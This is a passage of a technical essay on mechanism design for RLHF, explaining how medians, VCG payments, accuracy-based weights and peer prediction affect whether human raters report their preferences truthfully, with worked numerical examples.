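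The guarantee disappears if rewards can be negative. Suppose response a is worth 1 to each of four raters and −5 to Ruth, while b is worth −1 to each of the four and 5 to Ruth. The totals are −1 for a and 1 for b. Random dictatorship returns a with probability 4/5, so its expected total is −0.6, which is worse than tossing a coin. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* measures rewards relative to a model that chooses at random, and proves that in general no choice of drawing probabilities guarantees any positive share of the best welfare. The worst case arises when a few raters care strongly about something and most mildly want the opposite.

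The share also depends on where each rater's scale starts. If we add 1 to the rewards of the four raters and 5 to Ruth's, no reward is negative. The totals become 8 for a and 10 for b, and random dictatorship gets 8.4, or 84% of the best. Its loss in total reward is 1.6 both before and after the change. Bradley–Terry comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, so we can't determine the right share from preference data, however much we collect. The size of the loss is therefore more informative to a developer than the share.

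*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* also estimates how much welfare is lost to strategy-proofness on real choices. It fits a separate reward function to each person in four datasets, which cover kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses (2,387 annotators). Random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare in these datasets, and the loss was smaller where majorities were larger. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on which features were good but differed on how much they mattered. In the language model data, however, random dictatorship left some annotators worse off than a model that chose at random, as did standard RLHF and the policy with the highest total reward. The calculations assume that the recorded choices are honest, so they leave out any benefit from preventing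 dishonest ones.

### Preferences with a single peak

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem may not apply if a developer knows that some rankings won't occur. More rules may then be strategy-proof, because there are fewer preferences for which lying must not help a rater.

The classic example has alternatives on a line, such as the length of an answer. A rater has single-peaked preferences if she has an ideal length and likes an answer less the further it moves from that length in either direction. Suppose five raters' ideal lengths are 50, 120, 150, 200 and 400 words. If they report these lengths and the developer takes the median, the model will write 150 words. As with median scores, no rater can bring the result closer to her ideal by misreporting it. If the developer took the average instead, the result would be 184 words, and the rater who wants 400 could get 400 by reporting 1,480.

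We can partly explain this with a principle that *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* adapts from work by Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg. A method is strategy-proof exactly when every rater gets her favourite result from a menu that depends only on the other raters' reports. For the rater who wants 400 words, the menu contains every length from 120 to 150 words, and the median gives her 150, her favourite on that menu. If her preferences were not single-peaked and she preferred 120 words to 150, she could gain by reporting 100.

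Hervé Moulin described the whole family of such rules in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (1980). For k raters, the developer fixes k − 1 extra points in advance and takes the median of these points and the raters' k ideal points. Moulin proved that these are the only rules using just the ideal points that are anonymous, Pareto-optimal and strategy-proof. Putting half the extra points at each end of the line gives the ordinary median. If there are five raters and the developer puts three extra points at zero and one at the maximum length, the rule returns the second-lowest ideal length, which here is 120 words.

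Choosing the median length is strategy-proof and may also minimize the raters' total loss. It does so if every rater loses one unit of reward for each word by which the answer is longer or shorter than her ideal. The five raters lose 430 units in total at the median of 150 words, compared with 464 at the average of 184.

### Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Responses differ in more than length, and a developer learns what raters want only from noisy comparisons. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, which applies the median to several features at once and allows for estimation error. An MLE, or maximum-likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's labels most probable.

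The method assumes that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of d known features, such as detail and courtesy, and that each rater labels n pairs of responses. It has five steps:

1. Fit a Bradley–Terry model to each rater's labels separately. This gives d estimated weights for each rater.
2. Build a confidence set around each estimate, containing the weights that are still plausible given the rater's labels. The set is an ellipsoid. It is narrow in directions where the responses she compared differed a lot, and wide where they differed little.
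3. Pick one set of weights from each rater's confidence set and take the median of each weight separately. Doing this for every possible pick gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score each policy by the lowest expected reward it would have under any of the possible medians.
5. Return the policy with the highest score.

The pessimism in step 4 keeps the method from choosing a policy that looks good only because there is little data about it. With unlimited, varied data, each confidence set shrinks to a point, and the method chooses the best policy for the median weights.

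### How the method separates the features

A policy's feature averages are the average amounts of detail, courtesy and so on in its responses. If rater i has weights θ₁, …, θ_d and a policy has feature averages z₁, …, z_d, her expected reward is

θ₁z₁ + … + θ_d z_d.

Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the attainable feature averages fill a box. Each average has a lower and an upper limit, and the developer can set it anywhere between them, regardless of how she sets the others. She can therefore make responses more courteous without making them more or less detailed.

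Under this assumption, the best policy for a given set of weights sets each feature average to its upper limit if the weight is positive and to its lower limit if the weight is negative, so only the sign of each median weight matters. With an odd number of raters, the median is positive when most raters have a positive weight, so the method in effect takes a majority vote on each feature. A rater can't strengthen her vote by exaggerating, and voting against her own preference can only hurt her.

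Suppose there are two features, each average can be anything from −1 to 1, and the developer knows exactly which weights the raters report. Ruth's true weights are (2, −1), Sam's are (1, 3) and Tess's are (−1, 1).

| Method | Ruth reports | Combined weights | Feature averages | Reward to Ruth | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (2, −1) | (2/3, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 5 |
| Average | (2, −5) | (2/3, −1/3) | (1, −1) | 3 | −1 |
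| Median | (2, −1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 5 |
| Median | (2, −5) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 5 |

Under averaging, Ruth triples her reward by exaggerating her dislike of the second feature, and the total falls from 5 to −1. Under the median, Sam and Tess outvote her on that feature whatever she reports. They disagree about the first feature, so the outcomes she can get include (1, 1), worth 1 to her, and (−1, 1), worth −3, and she gets (1, 1) by reporting honestly.

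The box also excludes problems like the one used to prove the 1/k bound. There, every response has its own feature, so the feature averages are the response probabilities. These must add up to 1, so raising one means lowering another.

But the box does not guarantee high welfare. In the earlier example with two responses, suppose a scores 1 and b scores −1 on a single feature. Four raters give it a weight of 1 and Ruth gives it −5. The median weight is 1, so the method always returns a, for a total reward of −1. Random dictatorship gets −0.6 and the best policy gets 1. Like a majority vote between two responses, a majority vote on each feature ignores how much a rater cares, so the welfare guarantee also requires the median weights to be close to the average weights.

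### How much a rater can gain, and how much welfare is lost

A method is approximately strategy-proof if no rater can gain more than some small amount by lying. For Pessimistic Median of MLEs, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, rater i's gain is at most

C · κᵢ · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where C doesn't depend on n. The gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many comparisons from each rater halve the bound.

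The coverage term κᵢ measures how well the rater's comparisons cover the features that a policy might change. Let x be the difference between the features of the two responses in a comparison, and let Σᵢ be the average of xxᵀ over all her comparisons. Then κᵢ is the largest value of √(zᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ z) over all attainable feature averages z. Suppose there are two features, each feature's average can range from −1 to 1, and each comparison varies only one feature, by one unit. If half of the comparisons vary each feature, κᵢ is 2. If only one comparison in a hundred varies the second feature, κᵢ is about 10, and the rater needs about 25 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

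Bounds of this kind usually require the data to cover only the best policy, but here the data must cover every policy, because a lie could lead to any of them. Raters can't affect κᵢ by lying, since it depends on which pairs they see and not on their labels. If the developer only needs honesty to be approximately best for each rater when all the others are honest (an equilibrium), the data need to cover only the policy that honest reports produce.

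If all raters are honest, the loss of social welfare compared with the best policy is, with the same probability, at most

C · √(d · log(k/δ) / k) + C · k · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n) · κ*,

where κ* is the largest value of √(zᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ z) for any rater, with z now fixed at the best policy's feature averages. The first term comes from using the median instead of the average, and it shrinks as the number of raters grows. The second comes from estimation error. It grows with the number of raters, because an error in any rater's weights can move the median. To keep the second term constant, ten times as many raters would each have to label about 100 times as many pairs, or 1,000 times as many in total.

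The factor k remains even if all raters have identical rewards. A developer who knew the rewards were identical could pool the raters' labels and estimate one set of weights from kn comparisons, so protection against lying has a drawback even when nobody disagrees.

Both formulas are upper bounds, so the actual gain and loss may be much smaller. But the bounds are of little use for datasets of ordinary size. Suppose there are 15 features and every comparison varies each of them by one unit up or down, independently of the others. Without C and the logarithm, the bound on the gain is 15/√n, which falls below 0.1 only after 22,500 comparisons per rater. C can also be large, because when a rater almost always makes the same choice, it is hard to infer from her labels how strong her preference is. C grows with 2 + e^R + e^(−R), where R is the largest reward the model allows, and this factor is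 about 5 for R = 1 and 150 for R = 5.

#### Why a small incentive to lie remains

If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, honesty would be optimal in this setting. But when labels are noisy, a rater with a weak preference may gain by exaggerating it, because the labels may otherwise leave the sign of that preference uncertain.

In an example with one feature, the feature's average can be anything from −1 to 1. The estimated weights are 0.3 for Ruth, 1 for Sam and −1.2 for Tess, each with a margin of error of 0.5. Ruth's estimate happens to match her true weight, but the margin of error allows her weight, and therefore the median, to be anything from −0.2 to 0.8. Any policy with a nonzero feature average might then have a negative reward. To avoid that risk, the method sets the average to 0, which gives Ruth a reward of 0.

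If Ruth labels as if her weight were 0.8, her confidence set runs from 0.3 to 1.3, and so does the set of possible medians. The method now sets the feature average to 1, and her true reward rises from 0 to 0.3. With four times as many comparisons, the margin of error would be 0.25. Her honest labels would then show that her weight is positive, so she would have no reason to exaggerate.

Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that this kind of lie is harmless. They show that if a rater has a report that is at least as good for her as any other, whatever the others report, then that report never reverses the sign of a weight. The same welfare bound holds when all raters use such reports. In the example, Ruth's lie raises the total reward from 0 to 0.1.

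*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also limits the gain from lying instead of ruling it out. In its model, each group of raters cares only about how often the policy returns the group's favourite response. A group does best to name its true favourite but may still gain by misreporting its other preferences. The method bounds this gain when all groups behave strategically.

### How well the assumptions fit preference data

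#### Features and policies

The box assumption is hard to satisfy with real responses because their features tend to be correlated. For example, a more detailed answer is usually longer. If the attainable feature averages don't fill a box, a rater may gain by lying even when the developer knows the reported weights exactly.

Suppose the model can return only two responses, or a mixture of them. Response a has features (1, 0) and b has features (0, 1.2). Ruth's true weights are (2, 1), Sam's are (0, 2) and Tess's are (3, 5). The median weights are (2, 2), which make a worth 2 and b worth 2.4, so the method returns b. If Ruth reports (3, 1), the median weights become (3, 2), and the method returns a because a is now worth 3 and b is still worth 2.4. Her true reward rises from 1.2 to 2, while the total for all three raters falls from 9.6 to 5. The sizes of the median weights matter here, as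 well as their signs, because the developer must give up some of one feature to get more of the other.

The result also depends on how the developer describes the responses. In the earlier example with weights (2, −1), (1, 3) and (−1, 1), the median led to feature averages of (1, 1) and a total reward of 5. Suppose the developer replaces the two features with their sum and their difference. The raters' weights are now 0.5, 2 and 0 on the sum, and 1.5, −1 and −1 on the difference. The medians are 0.5 and −1, equivalent to weights of −0.5 and 1.5 on the original features. The method now chooses (−1, 1), for a total reward of 1, although neither the raters' preferences nor the available policies have changed. The guarantee no longer applies because the attainable averages of the new features form a diamond instead of a box. The internal features of a language model have no obvious natural axes,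 so a developer would have to find a description in which the box assumption is at least roughly true.

Linearity is less restrictive than it seems because the developer can add features. For instance, if a rater likes answers of medium length, their reward is linear in length and squared length. But the averages of length and squared length can't vary independently, so adding such features can break the box assumption. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, which also relies on linear rewards, notes that its guarantees are exact if the developer keeps the model's internal features fixed and trains only a linear layer on top. If training changes those features, or if they omit something raters care about, the guarantees hold only approximately.

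Its own approach avoids the box by having raters vote on each prompt instead of each feature. If the model must choose between two given responses to every prompt, a rater's expected reward is a sum over prompts, and an honest vote is best for every term. The developer can choose the response to each prompt independently, even when the features are closely linked. However, she must know roughly which prompts users will submit, and the argument requires that each have only two responses, because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem can apply again when there are three or more.

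#### Raters

Separate reward functions require developers to track which labels each rater gave. They can do this with paid raters, but *Users as Annotators* (2025) deals with feedback from ordinary, anonymous users, and it considers contracts, performance tests and questions with known answers infeasible for them. Medians are also vulnerable to duplicate accounts. In the example with three raters, Ruth could not change the outcome on the second feature because Sam and Tess outvoted her. With two extra accounts that copied her labels, she would outvote them three to two.

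Each rater must also label enough pairs, and together these pairs must vary every feature the policy might change. This is difficult when each rater sees only a small part of the data. A developer could group similar raters and estimate one reward function for each group, but a rater could then affect the estimate for her whole group.

The welfare guarantee assumes that raters' weights are independent draws from one distribution, and it requires the median weights to approach the average weights as more raters join. Kleine Buening and colleagues derive this convergence from the assumption that extreme weights are rare, which isn't enough to ensure it. Suppose each rater's weight on a feature is 1 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. No weight is extreme, but the average is −0.2 while the median of a large group is almost certainly 1. If the feature average can range from −1 to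 1, the method sets it to 1, for an average reward of −0.2, although −1 would give 0.2. Adding raters doesn't reduce this loss. The guarantee holds if the distribution is symmetric, because the average and the median are then the same. It is least reliable when a minority cares much more than the majority, which is also a bad case for random dictatorship.

#### Experimental evidence

The case for Pessimistic Median of MLEs rests on proofs. The abstract of Kleine Buening and colleagues' final paper mentions no experiment, either with a language model or with raters who have a reason to lie. The calculations on four datasets in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* test random dictatorship, not the median. A direct test would fit the median method to data with many labels per rater, let simulated raters search for lies that benefit them, and compare the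 welfare loss to that of a pooled reward model with the same raters.

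## Payments and rater weights as incentives to report truthfully

Without payments, a strategy-proof method either depends on special assumptions about preferences and policies or risks losing most of the achievable welfare. If a rater cares about both the trained model and money, the developer can instead charge her for the effect her report has on the other raters, and set the charge so that she never gains by lying.

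The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule out using payments to get raters to report truthfully. The theorem applies only if raters may rank the possible results in any order. With payments, a result consists of a response and a payment from each rater, and some rankings are excluded because every rater prefers to pay less for the same response.

### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment

The standard charge of this kind is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) charge, named after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. It assumes that each rater can put a monetary value on every response, and that she wants to maximise the winning response's value to her minus her charge.

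Let vᵢ(x) be the true value of response x to rater i, and bᵢ(x) the value she reports. In the version in Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, the response with the highest reported total, x*, wins, and rater i pays

pᵢ = maxₓ Σⱼ≠ᵢ bⱼ(x) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ bⱼ(x*).

The first term is the most that the other raters could have had without her, and the second is what they get with her. She therefore pays for the loss she causes them, by their own account. Her net benefit is

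vᵢ(x*) − pᵢ = [vᵢ(x*) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ bⱼ(x*)] − maxₓ Σⱼ≠ᵢ bⱼ(x).

Her report can't change the last term. Her report affects only which response wins, so she wants the one that makes the sum in brackets as large as possible. That response wins if she reports her true values, so she can't do better by lying, whatever the others report.

Suppose Ruth, Sam and Tess attach these values, in dollars, to three responses:

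| Response | Ruth | Sam | Tess | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 9 | 3 | 0 | 12 |
| b | 5 | 6 | 2 | 13 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

With honest reports, b wins. Without charges, Ruth could claim that a is worth 12 to her, which would raise its total to 15 and leave her 4 dollars better off. Under VCG, the same lie leaves her 1 dollar worse off. Sam and Tess together value a at 3, b at 8 and c at 5, so they would choose b without her. If she is honest, she doesn't change the outcome, pays nothing and has a net benefit of 5. If she lies, she pays 8 − 3 = 5 for a response worth 9 to her, so her net benefit is 4.

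Sam and Tess pay even when everyone is honest. Without Sam, a would beat b by 9 to 7, so he pays 2. Without Tess, a would beat b by 12 to 11, so she pays 1. Sam can't gain by understating his value for b. If he reports 5.5, b still wins and he still pays 2. If he reports 4, a wins, and his net benefit falls from 4 to 3.

### Groups that share a model

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies VCG to groups, such as hospitals in the same city, that jointly pay for one fine-tuned model. Each group reports a reward model and its number of members. Its payoff is the benefit it gets from the finished model, measured by its true reward model, minus what it pays. Rewards are non-negative and scaled so that each group's rewards either sum to 1 or have a maximum of 1.

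If group i has wᵢ members and policy π gives each of them an average reward of vᵢ(π), training maximises

Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ(π) − D(π),

where D(π) is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Group i's charge again equals the loss it causes the others, except that the drift penalty counts as part of their total. The developer works out the others' total benefit minus the penalty, first for a model trained without group i and then for the final model, and charges group i the difference.

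The same cancellation as before proves that reporting both its reward model and its size truthfully is a dominant strategy for each group. No charge is negative, and no honest group has a negative net benefit. The proof applies only to objectives that add up the groups' benefits, so it doesn't cover MaxMin-RLHF, whose objective depends only on the worst-off rater.

Sun and colleagues also prove that charges are necessary in most cases. Suppose a group gets some value from every response but values some more than others, and the trained model gives every response some probability. Without charges, the group can always gain by understating the value of its least favourite response. For common drift penalties, any other charges that make honesty a dominant strategy differ from these only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report.

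The main technical difficulty is computation, because each group's charge requires a model trained without that group. Ten groups would need ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The developer can compare the final model with checkpoints saved during its training, which takes no extra runs but loses the strict guarantee of honesty. Or she can stop the extra runs early, which keeps the guarantee but may produce negative charges.

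#### The experiments

The experiments used Llama-2 7B, a language model released by Meta in 2023, on two tasks. In the first, the model acted as an assistant, and one group valued harmless answers while the other valued humour. In the second, it summarised Reddit posts, and the groups valued summary quality and faithfulness to the post. Sun and colleagues trained a version of the model for each reward model and blended them in different proportions. The rule then chose the best blend for the reported preferences.

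They simulated two kinds of lie. A group either overstated its size or reported a reward model that exaggerated its differences from the other group's. Both lies raised the group's benefit from the model, but the charges rose by more, and honesty gave the highest net benefit for all three combinations of group sizes. The paper shows these results only as graphs. It gives figures for a simulation based on another paper's published scores, with three groups of sizes 3, 2 and 1 that value helpfulness, harmlessness and humour:

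| What the largest group reports | Benefit from the model | Charge | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its true size | 2.66 | 2.09 | 0.57 |
| One and a half times its size | 3.00 | 2.50 | 0.50 |

Larger lies can do more harm. With groups of sizes 3, 1 and 4, an extreme exaggeration by the first group raised its benefit from 0.79 to 3.00, but its net benefit after payment fell to −1.58. The total benefit to all groups fell from 5.37 to 3.00.

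The experiments involved no people, and reward models represented the groups' preferences. Because the rule picked the best option from a fixed set, the proof already guaranteed that truthful reporting would do best. The experiments add evidence that groups can gain from simple lies when nobody is charged.

This is early work, though Sun and colleagues have revised it since 2024. In later research, Kleine Buening and colleagues used medians instead of payments, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* reviews neural networks that learn both the winner and the payments from data, mostly for auctions. Some of these networks only discourage profitable lies, through a penalty during training. Others can represent only rules under which honesty is a dominant strategy, which gives a stronger guarantee but a narrower choice of rules.

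### Charging for opinions and for advertising

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* applies the VCG mechanism to raters who report how often the model should give each answer. Each rater wants the pooled probabilities to be close to her own and dislikes paying. The developer chooses the probabilities with the smallest total distance from all the reports and charges each rater for the extra distance she causes the others.

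In the earlier example, one rater wanted answer A 60% of the time, two wanted it 30% of the time, and the first could pull the average from 40% to 53% by reporting 100%. If raters measure distance by the squared difference, this method selects the average. When the first rater reports honestly, her distance is 0.04 and her charge is 2 × 0.01 = 0.02, for a total loss of 0.06. When she reports 100%, her distance falls to 0.004 but her charge rises to 0.109, for a larger total loss of 0.113. The paper's experiments test its methods for learning separate and combined reward models, but not the charges.

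Advertisers are the most natural parties to charge. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) considers companies that want a chatbot's replies to favour their products. The platform balances the advertisers' rewards against keeping the replies close to those of a model that serves the user.

Plain VCG doesn't work here, because its proof requires the platform to find the best possible policy for the reported values. If the platform finds only a good one, an advertiser might gain from a lie that happens to steer the search towards something better for her. Soumalias and colleagues instead generate a limited number of candidate replies and pick one at random, giving more weight to replies with high total reward. Their charges make honesty optimal for any set of candidates, however small. An honest advertiser's expected net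 benefit is

τ log Σ q(y) e^(r(y)/τ),

where the sum runs over the candidates, r(y) is her reward for reply y, q(y) is the chance of y if she had no influence, and τ sets how closely the platform sticks to the original model.

This is never less than the average of r(y) under q, so for a given set of candidates she does at least as well by taking part as by staying out. It can still be negative, because a reply that favours a competitor may hurt her whether or not she takes part. Soumalias and colleagues therefore can't promise every advertiser a non-negative net benefit. But in 1,250 simulated auctions with two advertisers each, advertisers gained on average by taking part. In these simulations, 20 candidates were enough to come close to the estimated optimum.

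### Weights that follow accuracy

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, object that payments involve "complicated billing issues" and reward raters with influence instead. In each round, raters report the probability that one response is better than another, and the developer averages their reports using weights. She then releases the model, observes which responses customers prefer, and multiplies each rater's weight by

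1 − α · (average squared error),

where the error is the difference between the rater's report and the customers' verdict, recorded as 1 or 0, and α sets the size of the penalty.

A rater in this model wants the largest possible total weight over all rounds. If she believes that the verdict will be 1 with probability q and she reports r, her expected squared error is

(r − q)² + q(1 − q).

This is smallest when r = q, so she should report what she believes. Over T rounds, the method's total error exceeds that of the best single rater by an amount that grows only like √T. With equal weights, the gap can grow in proportion to T. Hao and Duan illustrate this with a simulation in which the raters' preferences and the customers' verdicts are random numbers.

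Hao and Duan also claim that using the median can give raters a reason to misreport. Their conclusion differs from the earlier results about medians because they assume that each rater wants her own report to be the median, while the earlier results assume that she wants the median to be close to her true opinion.

A rater who cares about the model has a reason to lie even when weights are based on accuracy. Suppose Ruth and Sam have equal weights in the last round, and their true opinions are 60% and 30%. If Ruth reports honestly, the pooled value is 45%. If she reports 90%, the pooled value is 60%, which matches her true opinion, and she has no influence to lose in later rounds. Kleine Buening and colleagues also object that real raters care about the final policy.

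#### When there is no correct answer

Accuracy-based weights make sense if raters are forecasting something that the developer can later observe, but many disagreements aren't about such forecasts. Suppose 70% of customers prefer short answers, and a rater who likes long ones gives a short answer only a 10% chance of being better. Her expected squared error is 0.57, compared with 0.21 for a rater who reports 70%. If α = 0.1 and each round contains many pairs, after 50 rounds her weight is less than a sixth of the other rater's, although both reported their tastes honestly.

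Hao and Duan's proof assumes that each rater treats her own preference as the probability that customers will agree, so it doesn't cover a rater who knows that her taste is unusual. She would do better to report what she expects customers to prefer instead of what she prefers herself. That may suit a developer who wants to please most customers, but it defeats the purpose of asking people with different values.

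### Paying for effort

A careless rater only wants to finish quickly, so the developer has to make careful work more rewarding than guessing.

Scoring raters against known answers doesn't always encourage them to report truthfully. The Stanford chapter describes research on students who grade each other's work. Under one scoring rule, a student who gave every paper 80% could earn an accuracy score of 96% without reading anything. The researchers then looked for rules that maximise the difference in reward between careful and lazy grading.

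When the developer has no known answers, she can use peer prediction, which rewards a rater for agreeing with others. In the simplest version, a rater earns a dollar when her label matches that of a randomly chosen rater on the same pair of responses. If both try to judge the same quality, one rater's honest impression is evidence of the other's, and careful work raises the chance of a match. But they could also match every time by always choosing the first response. To prevent this, some versions subtract the rate at which two raters' labels match on different pairs, so that always choosing the first response earns nothing.

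Neither version works when raters truly differ. Suppose 70% of raters prefer the shorter answer in every pair and the rest prefer the longer one. A rater who prefers longer answers matches a random colleague 30% of the time if she is honest and 70% of the time if she pretends to prefer shorter ones. Because the order of the answers is random, labels on different pairs match half the time in both cases. With the correction, she therefore loses 20 cents per label if she is honest and earns 20 cents if she pretends. Under both versions, she makes more money by hiding the minority view that the developer may have hired her to provide.

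Comparing her only with like-minded raters would solve this, but the developer would have to know in advance who they are. Peer prediction also doesn't stop a rater who wants to steer the model. She will give a false label if its effect on the model is worth more to her than the payment she loses. Unlike a VCG charge, that loss doesn't depend on how much she harms the other raters.

### Can a developer charge raters?

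Raters normally expect to be paid, not charged. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* acknowledges that current practice includes no such charges, but suggests that a government agency could impose them through taxes, or a large AI company through individual payments that can be negative. A less drastic option is to pay each rater a fixed wage minus her VCG charge. The wage doesn't depend on her report, so it doesn't change her incentives. An honest rater's charge never exceeds what her influence is worth to her. For example, Sam pays 2 to get b instead of a, a change worth 3 to him. A wage above the largest plausible difference in value between outcomes would therefore keep every honest rater's pay positive.

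This answer still assumes that raters have a stake in the model. A paid rater who will never use it could honestly report that every response is worth nothing to her. She would still be paid, but the developer wouldn't learn which response is better.

Not every preference can be priced, either. A rich rater may offer 500 dollars for a result that matters just as much to someone who can offer only 5, and the rule would count the rich rater's preference a hundred times as heavily. A rater with a moral objection to a response may refuse to name any price. Sun and colleagues limit the effect of wealth by putting all reward models on the same scale, but they must then assume that a unit of reward is worth the same amount of money to every group. In their simulation, overstating its size gained the largest group 0.34 in benefit and cost it 0.41 in charges. If each unit of reward were worth two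 units of money to that group, the benefit would be 0.68 and the group would gain by overstating its size.

#### Where the money goes

In the example with Ruth, Sam and Tess, the developer collects 3 dollars. Refunding a third to each rater would give Ruth a reason to misreport. If she reported 9.9 for a instead of 9, response b would still win, but Sam's charge would rise to 2.9 and Tess's to 1.9, and Ruth's share of the refund would grow from 1 to 1.6.

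The developer could keep the money or give it to someone outside the group. But she can't count on it to cover her costs, because a rater who doesn't change the result pays nothing. Raising the charges by a fixed amount would preserve the incentive to report honestly, but Sun and colleagues prove that for some reports by the other groups, there is almost no room to raise them without leaving an honest group with a net loss.

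#### Collusion and multiple accounts

VCG protects against lies by one rater at a time. If Sam and Tess agree to each add 10 to their reported values for b, b wins by so much that neither rater's report alone changes the result. Both charges fall to zero, and the two raters save 3 dollars in total.

One person with two accounts can do more damage. Suppose Tess registers twice and reports from each account that c, her favourite, is worth 15 and the other responses are worth nothing. Response c wins with 30. If either account were missing, c would still beat a by 15 to 12, so neither account pays anything. The true total value falls from 13 to 5. Sun and colleagues' theorem covers a group that overstates its size, but not one that registers under two names.

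Defenders of payments can reply that these schemes suit cases where the raters are a few known organisations with budgets and contracts. A hospital, for example, can't easily pretend to be two hospitals. It already pays for software and may be able to say what a better model is worth to it. Collusion remains a risk, since so few organisations can easily talk to each other.

### Users who rate for free

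Many labels now come from users whom nobody pays. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better, and a developer can hardly charge her for her choice. *Users as Annotators* proposes a filter instead. The two answers come from different models, A and B, and the developer estimates from a small sample labelled by experts how often people prefer A's answer. If this share is μ, a user with attentiveness η, between 0 and 1, chooses A with probability

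1/2 + η(μ − 1/2).

With μ = 0.7, a fully attentive user chooses A 70% of the time, a user with η = 0.5 chooses it 60%, and a user who clicks at random chooses it 50%. The developer estimates each user's attentiveness from her past choices and trains only on labels from attentive users.

The filter, designed to remove careless labels, shares the weakness of peer prediction. A user who reads every answer closely but likes B's style as often as A's looks exactly like one who clicks at random, so the filter discards her labels. A strategic user can pass easily, because the basic estimate uses only how often she chose each model and ignores the content of the answers. She can choose A often enough on topics she doesn't care about, and label the answers on her own topic however she likes. If she can open new accounts for free, she can supply many such labels.
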